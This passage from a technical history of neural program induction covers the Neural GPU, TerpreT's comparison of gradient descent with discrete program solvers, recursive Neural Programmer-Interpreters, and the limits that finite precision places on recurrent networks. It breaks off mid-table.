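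Two of the groups doubted that gradient descent on a differentiable machine was the right way to search for programs. Joulin and Mikolov thought that discrete models might suit algorithms better, and that future work might combine discrete and continuous optimization. Kurach and colleagues found that standard methods had great difficulty training through a program's whole execution, and suggested searching in an easier, more abstract space instead.

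## 2015 and 2016: the Neural GPU, which learned multiplication and failed on unusual inputs

Kaiser and Sutskever, both at Google Brain, thought the Neural Turing Machine and its relatives were hard to train partly because they work one step at a time, which makes the unrolled network very deep. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, they proposed a network that updates every part of its memory at once and has no tape, stack or pointers. They named it after the graphics processing unit, a chip that performs the same operation on many numbers in parallel.

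### One update for the whole grid

The Neural GPU has the whole input before it starts. For an input of n symbols it sets up a grid with 4 rows and n columns, and each cell of the grid holds 24 numbers. The first row contains a code for each input symbol, and the other three rows start at zero. The network then updates the whole grid s:

new s = u · s + (1 − u) · tanh(U ∗ (r · s) + B)

The dots mean multiplication of matching entries, and tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The star is a convolution, in which each cell receives a weighted sum of its own contents and those of its eight neighbors, with the same weights U everywhere in the grid. The gates u and r come from similar convolutions and lie between 0 and 1. A cell keeps its old contents where u is 1 and replaces them where u is 0.

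The network applies two of these updates, each with its own weights, and repeats the pair n times. It then reads the answer from the first row, one symbol per cell. It has about 30,000 weights regardless of input length, but the grid grows with the input. Two 20-bit numbers with a multiplication sign between them make 41 symbols, so the grid holds 3,936 numbers. For two 2,000-bit numbers, it holds about 384,000.

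### Enough steps to multiply

On an input of n symbols, the Neural GPU updates 4n cells in each of n rounds, so its total work grows as n². A recurrent network that makes one update per symbol does work proportional to n. Schoolbook multiplication of two d-bit numbers needs d² products of single bits, and Kaiser and Sutskever point out that nobody knows a linear-time method for long multiplication. This is why Zaremba and Sutskever had kept one factor small in *Learning to Execute*.

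Each cell of the Neural GPU takes input only from its neighbors, so doing n² work isn't enough if the work can't reach the right digits. Kaiser and Sutskever address this by comparing the model to cellular automata, whose cells have the same limit. Atrubin's algorithm lets such an automaton multiply two n-bit numbers in a number of steps proportional to n, because all the cells work at the same time.

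The comparison makes it plausible that good weights exist, although the cells of a Neural GPU hold continuous values. A 2019 proof showed that the design is Turing complete if its numbers can have unlimited digits. The network that Kaiser and Sutskever trained stops after n rounds, so even with ideal weights it could run only algorithms that finish in that time.

Information can move one column per update, or two per round. In n rounds it can cross the grid and come back, which is enough to bring the digits of two numbers together and to pass a carry from one end of a sum to the other.

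### No errors up to 2,000 bits

Kaiser and Sutskever trained on numbers of up to 20 bits, with 10,000 random examples for each length. The two numbers came one after the other, with the lowest bit first. These are the percentages of test cases in which every bit of the answer was right:

| Task | Bits per number | Neural GPU | Stack network | LSTM with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
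| Addition | 25 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Addition | 100 | 100 | 88 | 0 |
| Addition | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Addition | 2,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 100 | not tested | 0 |
| Multiplication | 200 | 100 | not tested | 0 |
| Multiplication | 2,000 | 100 | not tested | 0 |

The stack network is Joulin and Mikolov's. The LSTM had about 200,000 weights and could use attention to look back at any part of the input, but it couldn't even fit the training examples for multiplication. The Neural GPU also copied, reversed, duplicated and sorted strings of bits without error at every length tested, up to about 4,000 symbols.

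The Neural GPU was the first neural network to learn an algorithm with more than linear running time and perform it on inputs much longer than those in its training data. Its designers supplied less of the solution than in most systems from the same period, since the network had no built-in arithmetic and was trained only on inputs and outputs.

But each of these results came from a search over 729 training runs, with three values for each of six settings and a different random start for each run. Many runs worked on 200-bit numbers, but usually only a few worked on 2,000-bit ones. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* reports a lower success rate for multiplication. With noise added to the gradient, 58 of 7,290 trials had an error below 1% on 200-bit numbers, compared with 28 without it.

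Kaiser and Sutskever mostly solved the separate problem of fitting the training data. They began with six sets of weights, which the network used in rotation, and gradually forced them to become identical. The network had trouble fitting the multiplication examples without this technique. Almost all of the 729 runs that used it fitted the examples, but most of those runs still failed at 2,000 bits.

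Small inaccuracies probably explain part of the difference. As in an LSTM, a gate slightly below 1 lets a stored number fade a little each round, and 2,000-bit numbers take 4,001 rounds, compared with 41 for 20-bit numbers. Kaiser and Sutskever stretched the gates' range slightly and cut it off at 0 and 1, so that a gate could reach exactly 1 and hold a value indefinitely. They found that this helped a little.

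Averaging the outputs of five trained Neural GPUs almost always gave perfect answers on the binary tasks. Zaremba had tried averaging LSTMs that added numbers, and it hadn't worked. The Neural GPUs evidently made different mistakes on random inputs, as one would expect if they had all learned roughly the right procedure.

### Larger networks and an intermediate number base

A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied which networks succeeded. The results depended so much on the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, that a single run said little about a design. They therefore trained about 15 copies of each design on each of 13 tasks and counted how many got more than 99% of the answers right:

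| Numbers stored per cell | Succeeded on the training data | Succeeded on much longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 70% | 41% |
| 128 | 99% | 53% |
| 256 | 100% | 53% |

At the largest size, every network fitted its training data, but almost half failed on longer inputs. Batch normalization, a common way to stabilize training, raised success on the training data from 70% to 85% in the small networks but lowered success on longer inputs from 41% to 26%. In the middle-sized networks, starting with one set of weights instead of six lowered success on the training data to 77% and raised success on longer inputs to 62%. So starting with six sets, which Kaiser and Sutskever needed for multiplication, did not generally improve generalization.

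The original Neural GPU had failed to learn decimal multiplication. Price and colleagues got it to work by teaching the same network to multiply in other bases first:

| Order of training | 128 numbers per cell | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10 only | Fails | Fails | Struggles |
| Base 2, then 10 | Fails | Struggles | Struggles |
| Base 2, then 5, then 10 | Struggles | Works | Works |
| Base 2, then 4, then 10 | Works | Works | Works |

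When trained only on decimal multiplication, the largest network fitted the training examples perfectly but could not multiply longer numbers. Base 4 worked better than base 5 as an intermediate step between binary and decimal, perhaps because a base-4 digit is two binary digits, so much of the binary procedure still applies.

The curriculum mattered as much when the network had to multiply three binary numbers, which it couldn't learn to do directly. If it learned to multiply two numbers first, it fitted the training examples with three but got every longer example wrong. It did better when the number of factors varied at random throughout training, though still far from perfectly.

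The hardest task was to evaluate binary expressions with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, following the order of operations. After training on expressions of 41 symbols, the network got 30% of expressions with 201 symbols completely right. This is impressive, but a correct program would get all of them right.

### Why random tests miss long carries

Price and colleagues then tested inputs that random sampling would almost never produce. The Neural GPU failed most clearly on sums such as 0111...1 + 0000...1, in which one carry has to travel through the whole number.

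A column in a binary sum passes on an incoming carry only if its two bits are a 0 and a 1. If both are 0 the carry stops there, and if both are 1 the column produces a carry of its own anyway. Random bits differ half the time, so a carry that has just started crosses the next k columns with probability

(1/2)ᵏ = 2⁻ᵏ

A carry in a random sum has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of crossing 20 or more columns. A random 2,000-bit sum has about 500 columns in which both bits are 1 and a carry can start, so only about one such sum in 2,100 contains a carry that long. A network that lost every carry after 20 columns would still get more than 99.9% of random 2,000-bit sums exactly right. The perfect score on random 2,000-bit additions in 2015 therefore doesn't show that the network could carry reliably.

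In binary addition, the networks that Price and colleagues trained typically failed when a carry had to cross more than 20 columns. In decimal addition, where a random column passes on a carry only one time in ten, most trained networks became unreliable after 6 columns. In both bases, the chance of a carry crossing that many random columns is about one in a million, which suggests that the networks learned to handle carries about as long as those in their training data.

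Another experiment supports this explanation. Price and colleagues added examples with long carries to the training data. The training numbers had at most 20 digits, so no carry could span more than 20 columns. The networks then usually got carries of 20 columns right, but not carries of 30.

The network had enough time for these sums. Two 30-digit numbers make 61 symbols, so it runs for 61 rounds, in which a signal can travel 122 columns. Some random seeds also gave much better results with the same design. Price and colleagues trained a decimal adder from 1,121 seeds and recorded how long a carry had to be before the network was wrong more than half the time:

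| Length of carry at which errors passed 50% | Share of the 1,121 networks |
|---|---|
| 7 to 9 columns | 94% |
| At least 33 | About 5% |
| At least 52 | 1% |
| 112 | The best network |

Almost none fell between 9 and 33. The gap suggests that training produced one of two kinds of solution, and that the better kind was rare. Even the better networks eventually failed to propagate the carry.

Price and colleagues estimated from this distribution that it would take about 200 million training runs to find a network that could carry across 1,000 digits. The estimate is very rough (fitting a power law to the last three rows of the table gives a few million), but trying more seeds would be impractical either way.

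### 2 × 2 with zeros in front

One Neural GPU trained to multiply decimal numbers made errors on fewer than 1% of random pairs of 100-digit numbers, and it multiplied 2 by 2 correctly. But it got 2 × 2 wrong when Price and colleagues wrote each 2 with 99 zeros in front of it. In this and similar cases, it put a block of nonzero digits in the middle of what should have been a long row of zeros. It still got 3 × 3 and 3 × 5 right in the same format. Another network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits written this way.

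The chance that two random 100-digit numbers both start with 99 zeros is 10⁻¹⁹⁸, so no random test would include this case. A person who knew long multiplication would find it easier than a typical 100-digit problem, because almost every partial product is zero. It was harder for the network, probably because long rows of identical digits put the grid into states that were rare in training. Price and colleagues compare these inputs to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of changes too small for people to notice.

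Networks trained from different seeds failed on different numbers with leading zeros, so averaging several networks removed those errors. Averaging didn't help with long carries, because all the networks failed on them. This suggests that the networks learned a roughly correct method but sometimes executed it wrongly on numbers with leading zeros, and that the method itself couldn't handle long carries.

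### The "true algorithm"

Price and colleagues define the "true" algorithm as one that works on all conceivable inputs, not only those that tend to occur in the training data. They conclude that their networks did not learn it as well as they had hoped. They also say there was no formal reason to expect the networks to succeed on longer inputs.

The conclusion is right, and long carries are good evidence for it. The correct rule is so simple that Solomonoff induction, which favors the shortest program, would have selected it. Gradient descent usually didn't, even though it had found a method that multiplied random numbers a hundred times longer than those in training.

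The 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* describes the Neural GPU as "more of a mental mathematician than a principled problem solver". The comparison fits the model's errors with carries, which people also lose track of when they do arithmetic in their heads. It fits less well with the model's failure on 2 × 2 written with extra zeros, which people would not get wrong.

In autumn 2016, Zaremba also gave a lecture called "Turing-complete neural-network based models" in UC Berkeley's deep learning course *CS 294-131*. Researchers still described these networks by what they could compute in principle, although his own experiments had already shown that this was a poor predictor of what they would learn.

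### A faster version

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, made the network simpler and much quicker to train. They replaced the smooth activation functions in the update with straight lines that level off at both ends, and added a small penalty to keep units from getting stuck on the flat parts. They also let the gates copy values from neighboring cells as well as the same cell, which made it easier to move digits across the grid. They used one set of weights from the start.

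Their network learned binary multiplication in about 800 training steps, compared with 30,000 for the original Neural GPU. All five training runs reached about 99% accuracy on 200-bit numbers. The straight-line activation functions mattered most. Without them, the networks fitted the training data easily but did badly on longer numbers. This makes sense if the task needs exact values, which sigmoid units had also made difficult in the Turing machine proofs.

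The 99% is the accuracy per bit, whereas Kaiser and Sutskever had counted whole answers. An answer to a 200-bit multiplication with 99% of its 401 output symbols right has about four mistakes. Freivalds and Liepins's results show less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than in training for only two of their five models, although their introduction claims it for all five. The best network got 19 of 1,024 multiplications of 2,000-bit numbers wrong. Most of the networks also made a few mistakes on short numbers, sometimes on examples from the training set.

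The networks also learned decimal multiplication without the sequence of bases when each decimal digit was written as four bits. After training on 5-digit numbers, two of five networks had less than 1% error on 50-digit ones.

None of this shows that the new version could handle long carries. Freivalds and Liepins report accuracy only on random inputs, which almost never contain long carries. They cite Price and colleagues for possible causes of the remaining errors and write that generalization to arbitrarily long inputs is still an open problem. The straight-line units could plausibly help preserve a carry for longer, but showing this would require a test on sums built to contain long carries.

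### Tests with repeated digits, and proofs

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2025) tests networks on unusual inputs as well as random ones, and reports two lengths for each network. The first is the greatest length at which the network makes no mistakes on random inputs. The second is the greatest length at which it also makes no mistakes on any pair of numbers that each repeat a single digit, such as 777...7 and 222...2. The paper lists the Neural GPU at 2,000 bits or more on the first measure, but at no more than 20 bits for addition and 8 for multiplication on the second.

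The second pair of figures slightly understates the models' ability, since the best decimal adders in the 2016 experiments carried across dozens of digits. The test also doesn't check whether an adder can carry across many columns. In binary, every column of 111...1 + 111...1 starts a new carry, and 111...1 + 000...0 has no carries at all. In base 10 too, no carry has to travel far when each number repeats a single digit, so an adder that lost every carry after 20 columns would pass.

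In later work, Papazov and colleagues supplemented this test with proofs. As Giles and his colleagues did in 1991, they extracted a small finite machine from each trained controller by grouping together internal states that lay close to one another. They then proved by induction that the extracted machines add and multiply correctly for numbers of every length, in binary and in decimal, including cases with long carries and leading zeros.

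The guarantee extends to the neural controller itself only if we assume that it keeps following the extracted machine on inputs that were never run. This assumption was checked by experiment but not proved. Unlike the Neural GPU, the controllers also had a record of every step to learn from.

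## 2016 and 2017: testing gradient descent against other ways of finding programs

Until 2016, researchers who trained networks to learn programs mostly compared them with other neural networks. But computer scientists had been inferring programs from examples since the 1970s with methods that don't use gradients. That work led to FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that infers how to edit a column of text from a few examples. In *TerpreT* (2016), Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues tested gradient descent and three other kinds of solver on the same set of problems. As far as they knew, nobody had made such a comparison before.

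### One description for four solvers

TerpreT is a small language for describing a machine whose program is unknown. The description lists the unknown parts, such as which instruction goes on line 3 and which registers it uses, and gives the rules for running the machine. A compiler translates this description, with some example inputs and outputs, into a form each solver can handle. The solver then tries to fill in the unknown parts so that the machine produces the right outputs. The result is readable source code, whereas the Neural Turing Machine and its successors kept their programs in a controller's weights.

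For gradient descent, the compiler produces a differentiable interpreter, which generalizes the method of Kurach and colleagues' random-access machine. It gives every option for each unknown part a probability and runs all the options at once. Suppose a circuit has one unknown gate, which could be AND, OR or XOR with probability 1/3 each. If both inputs are 1, AND and OR output 1 and XOR outputs 0, so the circuit outputs 0 with probability 1/3. If 0 is the correct output, the error is −log(1/3), or about 1.1, and gradient descent reduces it by making XOR more likely. In a longer program the interpreter passes such probabilities from step to step, and training minimizes

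−Σ log μ(correct value)

where μ is the probability that the interpreter gives to the correct value, and the sum runs over all the outputs in the examples. The error reaches zero when each unknown part has all its probability on one option and the resulting program fits every example.

Like the random-access machine, the interpreter treats the inputs to each operation as independent, which is only an approximation.

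The other three solvers work differently:

- A linear-programming solver expresses the machine's rules as linear constraints on the same probabilities. Allowing fractions makes the problem easier, but the answer may then not correspond to any program. Requiring every value to be 0 or 1 avoids this.
- A satisfiability solver, Z3, receives the rules and examples as one large logical formula and looks for values that make it true.
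- Sketch, a program synthesizer from 2008, fills holes in a partly written program. Given h · x = x + x + x, for example, it finds h = 3. It looks for values that work on a few inputs, searches for an input on which they fail, adds that input to its list and tries again.

### Twelve small programs

Gaunt and colleagues wrote twelve tasks for four kinds of machine. One was a Turing machine with a five-cell tape, and another was a circuit of logic gates. The other two had registers, memory and jumps. The "basic block" machine selects where to go next after every instruction, while the "assembly" machine runs its lines in order unless it reaches a jump.

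For gradient descent, they generally tried 120 combinations of training settings with 20 random starts each. The other solvers got one run of up to four hours. The table shows how often gradient descent succeeded and how many seconds the others took:

| Task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Linear programming | Z3 | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
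| Turing machine: invert bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 51% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing machine: insert a 0 at the start | 10⁹ | 100% | 37% | 17 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 10⁹ | 25% | 2% | 192 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: swap two bits if a third is 1 | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Circuit: add two bits and a carry | 10¹³ | 0 | 0 | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: add two 2-bit numbers | 10²² | 0 | 0 | 13,077 | 174 | 355 |
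| Basic blocks: look up an array item | 10¹⁴ | 50% | 1.1% | 98 | 14 | 4.3 |
| Basic blocks: subtract 1 from every item | 10¹⁹ | 5% | 0.04% | Failed | Failed | 559 |
| Basic blocks: find a linked-list item | 10³³ | 0 | 0 | Failed | Failed | 5,493 |
| Assembly: look up an array item | 10¹³ | 90% | 16% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
| Assembly: subtract 1 from every item | 10²⁰ | 0 | 0 | Failed | Failed | 69 |
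| Assembly: find a linked-list item | 10²⁹ | 0 | 0 | Failed | Failed | 17 |

Sketch solved all twelve tasks, Z3 and linear programming solved eight each, and gradient descent solved six. Gradient descent solved one of those six, subtracting 1 with basic blocks, in only one of 2,400 runs.

Three ReLU units or five logic gates can add two bits and a carry, which is one column of binary addition. The solvers received eight examples, enough to cover every combination of three bits. Gradient descent still failed in all 2,400 runs, and each run took at least 35 times as long as Z3 took to solve the task. When Gaunt and colleagues let training run five times longer, 3 of 2,400 runs succeeded.

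Gradient descent did better when it had more gates than it needed. It built a NAND gate in 36% of runs from random starts with two gates and two wires, and in 60% with three of each. Extra gates and wires also helped on the one-column adder, whereas Sketch generally slowed down as the circuit grew. With more dimensions, training is less likely to reach a point where every direction makes the error worse. This may be part of why large neural networks train so much more easily than these small circuits.

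Sketch's speed also depended on the choice of machine. It found the linked-list program over 300 times faster on the assembly machine than on the basic-block machine, although both can express the same programs.

### How gradient descent gets stuck on a ring of bits

To see why gradient descent failed, Gaunt and colleagues studied a simpler problem, in which K bits are arranged in a ring. The first bit is 0 and every bit must equal its neighbors, so all the bits are 0. A discrete solver can work this out by going around the ring one bit at a time.

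Gradient descent instead starts with a random probability that each unknown bit is 1. If two neighbors have probabilities p and q, they are equal with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and training tries to raise this for every pair. But different parts of the ring can settle on different values, for example:

0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0

The bit between the first 0 and the 1s has probability m of being 1, so it matches its left neighbor with probability 1 − m and its right neighbor with probability m. Training maximizes log(1 − m) + log m, which is highest at m = ½, so m stays there. The 1s already match one another, so training doesn't move them toward 0. Changing all of them together would solve the problem, but the slope doesn't point toward that change.

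Gaunt and colleagues prove that the slope is zero at no fewer than 2^((K−1)/2) wrong arrangements of this kind, or about 3 billion for 64 bits. A point with zero slope doesn't always trap training, so they also measured how often training found the right answer:

| Number of bits | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
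| With noise and other aids, best settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| With noise and other aids, all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The 80% for 64 bits comes from one lucky combination of settings for which the random start hardly mattered. Something similar to what happens in the ring could happen in a program. Two groups of instructions might end up using different registers for the same value, so that changing either group alone would make the error worse.

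### What the comparison leaves open

All of these programs are tiny; the linked-list program, for example, has ten lines of assembly and eight memory cells. The examples are also free of errors. Z3 and Sketch, as used here, must satisfy every example exactly, so a single wrong example could leave them without a solution. Gradient descent has two advantages that don't matter in these benchmarks. It can accept a small error on some examples, and it can train an interpreter together with a neural network that reads images.

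Discrete search also has limits. No solver found a 22-line program for merging two sorted lists, even after 40 hours. Kurach and colleagues' random-access machine had done better on a merging task, and Gaunt and colleagues suspect that its neural controller and parallel operations made training easier. But the machine relied on mixtures of values, while Gaunt and colleagues counted only definite programs as successes, so the results may conflict less than they seem to.

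In these experiments, gradient descent chose program instructions rather than training a recurrent network. The results are strong evidence that gradient descent is a poor way to search for short source code, but only indirect evidence about what a large recurrent network can learn.

Gaunt and colleagues remained optimistic about machine learning for problems with more data or with descriptions in ordinary language. Tarlow (2016), one of the TerpreT team, soon presented DeepCoder, which used a neural network to guide a discrete search, making it about ten times faster. But the 2018 survey *Recent Advances in Neural Program Synthesis* judged that neural methods were still far from competitive with most existing methods.

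### The NAMPI workshop

In December 2016 the two research communities met at a NIPS workshop in Barcelona. Its web page, NAMPI's *Neural Abstract Machines & Program Induction Workshop* (2016), describes "little communication and collaboration" between fields that shared a goal. Graves, Grefenstette and Schmidhuber spoke about neural networks. Stephen Muggleton represented inductive logic programming, which infers logical rules from examples, and Martin Vechev spoke about program synthesis. The day ended with an hour-long debate among researchers from several of these fields.

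The organizers, who included Reed and de Freitas, also wanted to agree on standard benchmarks. Although the workshop was devoted largely to neural networks, they gave the best paper award to a short version of *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016), in which gradient descent did worse than other ways of finding programs.

### Grefenstette's argument against likelihood training

In his talk, Grefenstette accepted Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem but argued that simple recurrent networks cannot learn Turing machines. He had made the same case at a summer school earlier that year, and Synced's *Beyond Seq2Seq with Augmented RNNs* (2017) summarizes it. In his slides, *Recurrent Neural Networks and Models of Computations*, he limits this claim to ordinary maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts the weights to make the correct outputs in the training data more probable.

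Part of his argument is that a Turing machine can move back and forth over its tape for any number of steps, while a recurrent network receives its input in a fixed order. The data also determine how many steps the network runs, as they did for Zaremba and Sutskever's LSTM.

He also argued that training a network to maximize likelihood does not push it to learn structure that holds beyond its training range. Suppose the training data contain aⁿbⁿ for every n from 0 to N. A grammar can list each string separately, which takes N + 1 rules, or it can use two rules, "start with nothing" and "put an a in front and a b behind". Both describe the data perfectly. The usual penalties on complicated networks might favor the shorter grammar, but according to Synced, Grefenstette thought it "insane" to expect them to produce a structured program.

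His main example is the plain LSTM's failure at copying. After training on sequences of 8 to 64 symbols, it fails as soon as the length reaches 65, and giving it more weights doesn't help. Because training includes no longer sequences, a network that can copy only up to 64 symbols scores just as well in training as one that can copy sequences of any length.

The example supports his point about likelihood better than his point about steps, since copying takes only one step per symbol. But even the point about likelihood needs qualifying, because his own group's LSTMs with queues copied strings longer than any in training, and Gers and colleagues' LSTM counted far past its training range. The training data didn't reward success on longer strings in either case. The networks generalized because of their design or the training method, which is presumably why Grefenstette recommended separating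 the controller from the memory. He called his comparison of recurrent networks with finite automata "not a proof", and acknowledged that the Neural Turing Machine generalized better, though he doubted it would learn a general algorithm.

The optimists replied by building more structure into the model. In his workshop talk, *In Search of Strong Generalization*, Tarlow asked his audience to imagine a short program that adds two numbers digit by digit, then to change it so that it works only up to 20 digits. The change requires extra code, so a learner biased toward short, natural source code will tend to choose the general program. This is Solomonoff's idea, but with an ordinary language such as Python, because Tarlow thought the details of the language mattered. He added that source code is a bad starting point for other tasks, such as classifying images.

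Tarlow also presented networks that work directly on graphs, passing information between connected points. On one shortest-path task, such a network was always right after 50 training examples, while an LSTM was right only about 10% of the time after 950. But someone has to turn the data into a graph first, which Tarlow acknowledged isn't always easy. In his reply he therefore accepted much of Grefenstette's argument, though they still disagreed about how much of the structure the designers would have to supply.

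### Recursive programs and a finite check

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, supplied a great deal of structure and got a proof in return. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, which learns from execution traces, and changed the traces so that programs call themselves. In the original addition trace, a loop goes through the columns. The recursive version looks like this:

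```
add
    add one column
    move all four pointers left
    add
```

The network resets its LSTM state to zero whenever it calls a program, so the inner "add" starts with no memory of the earlier columns. The network writes any carry on the scratch pad. Each call does the same short job whether the numbers have 3 digits or 3 million. In the loop version, the LSTM state continues through the whole sum, so after 500 columns the network may be in a state that nobody has tested.

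Every recursive call is short, so only finitely many situations can arise in one. When the task is adding two numbers, a call involves at most two neighboring columns and a carry. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits and the carry has two possible values, which gives 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 cases. The left end of the numbers, where there is no next column, adds 100 cases without an incoming carry and 81 with one, because the leading digits of a longer number can't be 0. The total of 20,181 matches the number of test sums that Cai and colleagues used.

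The trained network took exactly the right steps on all of them, so by induction it adds numbers of every length. A carry across 1,000 columns just repeats a case that they had already checked, which rules out the long-carry failures of the Neural GPU. (The count assumes two numbers of equal length without leading zeros, but a slightly larger set of tests would remove those restrictions.)

Cai and colleagues' proof also covers the neural network itself, because the same inputs from the same starting state always produce the same outputs, but they have to assume that the scratch pad and pointers work at any length. Papazov and colleagues' later proofs instead cover machines extracted from their networks.

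They applied the method to four tasks. Topological sort, the least familiar of these, orders items so that each comes after everything it depends on:

| Task | Training traces | With loops | With recursion | Tests needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits | Correct up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort | 3, with 6 or 7 items | 87% at 7 items, 7% at 8, 0% at 9 | 100% up to 70 items | 1 array of 10 items |
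| Topological sort | 6, with 5 or 7 items | Correct up to 120 items | Correct up to 120 items | 73 graphs |
| Quicksort | 4, with 5 items | 100% at 7 items, 20% at 22, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 items | 1 array of 10 items |

The looping version also passed every test in two of the four tasks, so recursion added only the guarantee there. In the two sorting tasks, the recursive version also succeeded where the looping version failed. The looping bubble sort failed on inputs just longer than those in training, much like Grefenstette's copying LSTM.

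One array is enough to check a sorting program because the network receives only the result of each comparison and a few signals about the pointers, not the numbers themselves. Sorting ten items can produce every situation these inputs allow. Cai and colleagues first gave the bubble-sort network the actual numbers, but that made the set of cases much larger and harder to construct. They also simplified their quicksort to make it easier to verify. For images or speech, there would be too many cases to list.

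The main drawback is still the supervision, since someone has to write the recursive program that produces the traces. The traces also have to include all of the recursion. An earlier version of bubble sort needed three recursive calls, and when the training traces included only one of them, the network sorted just 23% of three-item arrays.

*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (2019) requires less supervision. It replaces the traces with a library of programs to learn and tests of whether each has run correctly. The designers still decide which smaller programs the task needs, but the network finds the steps.

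## 2018 to 2023: what recurrent networks compute with limited precision

By 2018, researchers knew a fair amount about what training could and couldn't find, but the best-known theorem about recurrent networks still assumed unlimited numerical precision and unlimited time. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) describes how removing these assumptions can move recurrent networks from the top of the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of machine needed to recognize them, to the bottom.

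### Fifteen symbols in 32 bits

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, studied recurrent networks as people use them on text, with one step per symbol and each number typically stored in 32 bits. Siegelmann and Sontag's construction needs far more than 32 bits. It pushes a 0 onto a stack by replacing the stored number g with g/4 + 1/4, and Weiss and colleagues calculate that this reaches the 32-bit limit after roughly 15 pushes.

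Writing g in binary shows where the figure comes from:

| Zeros pushed | g | g in binary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 5/16 | 0.0101 |
| 3 | 21/64 | 0.010101 |
| k | (1 − 4⁻ᵏ)/3 | 0. followed by k copies of 01 |

Each push adds two binary digits. If one of the 32 bits holds the sign, the other 31 have room for 15 symbols. The standard 32-bit floating-point format has room for slightly fewer, because it uses eight bits for an exponent and keeps only 24 significant binary digits. The thirteenth push should increase g by 4⁻¹³, but the computer rounds the increase away, so the network can't distinguish 13 zeros from 12.

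In their talk slides, Weiss and colleagues call the assumptions of the original proof "unreasonable". They also doubt that backpropagation would find the carefully arranged weights the proof relies on, even with enough precision.

*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, under the realistic assumption of finite precision, simple recurrent networks are exactly as powerful as finite automata. The proof turns an automaton into a network with one ReLU unit for each pair of a state and an input symbol, so the two-state automaton that checks whether a binary string has an even number of 1s needs four units.

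### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU cannot

Weiss and colleagues found that some other recurrent networks can do more, because they can count. They compared the LSTM with the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler design from 2014 that people often treated as almost equivalent. The two update their memory like this:

LSTM: s(t) = f(t) · s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

GRU: h(t) = z(t) · h(t−1) + (1 − z(t)) · g(t)

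The gates f, i and z lie between 0 and 1, and the new content g lies between −1 and 1. The LSTM has separate gates for keeping the old value and adding the new one, so a memory cell can work as a counter:

| Operation | f | i | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Keep the count | 1 | 0 | anything |
| Reset to 0 | 0 | 0 | anything |

These settings are all at the ends of each unit's range, where a sigmoid is flat and small errors in its input barely change its output. That makes them fairly easy to reach and maintain.

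The GRU uses one gate to set both how much of the old value to keep and how much of the new candidate to add, so each new value is a weighted average of two numbers between −1 and 1 and stays in that range. It could count by halving its value for each a, but a 32-bit floating-point number reaches zero after about 150 halvings, and the update cannot double the value to count back down. The gate would also have to stay at exactly one half, where the sigmoid is steepest and small errors in its input change the gate most.

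A simple network with tanh units has the same problem. It can count in steps small enough for the string lengths in its training data, but on longer strings the count reaches the end of the range. A simple network with ReLU units has no upper limit, so it can count the a's in one unit and the b's in another, then compare them. In practice, ReLU networks are hard to train because their gradients explode. Lan and colleagues also describe a 2023 proof by El-Naggar and others that, for a small ReLU network, the weights that count correctly are not at an optimum of the usual error functions.

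Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network can't count in binary, with one bounded unit per digit, if one symbol has to increase the count and another has to decrease it. Each input symbol adds a fixed vector before the tanh, so the difference between the pre-tanh results for "up" and "down" is the same from every state. From 1 (001), going up gives 010 and going down gives 000, so "up" must add more than "down" to the middle digit. From 3 (011), going up gives 100 and going down gives 010, so "up" must add less, which is a contradiction. The proof rules out only this way of storing the count, and a simple network can still count up to a fixed limit by acting as a finite automaton.

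Limited precision also limits how high an LSTM can count. A 32-bit floating-point counter that goes up by 1 stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number rounds back to the same number. This is a much milder limit than a stack of 12 or 15 symbols, because counting to n takes only about log₂ n bits, while storing a stack of n symbols takes at least n bits.

Counters can't replace a stack, though. Suppose a machine must read a string of a's and b's, then a marker, then check that the first string follows in reverse. A machine with q control states and k counters can be in at most

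q · (2n + 1)ᵏ

different situations after n symbols, since each counter lies between −n and n. With four states and two counters, that is 2,500 after 12 symbols. There are 4,096 strings of that length, so two different strings must leave the machine in the same situation, and it can't know which one to expect in reverse. More counters only postpone the problem, because 2ⁿ eventually outgrows any power of n.

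### Counting in trained networks

To see whether training would find the counters, Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each. They used strings up to n = 100 for aⁿbⁿ and up to n = 50 for aⁿbⁿcⁿ. The test strings in the last two rows had slightly different numbers of each letter, off by at most two from a shared n:

| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
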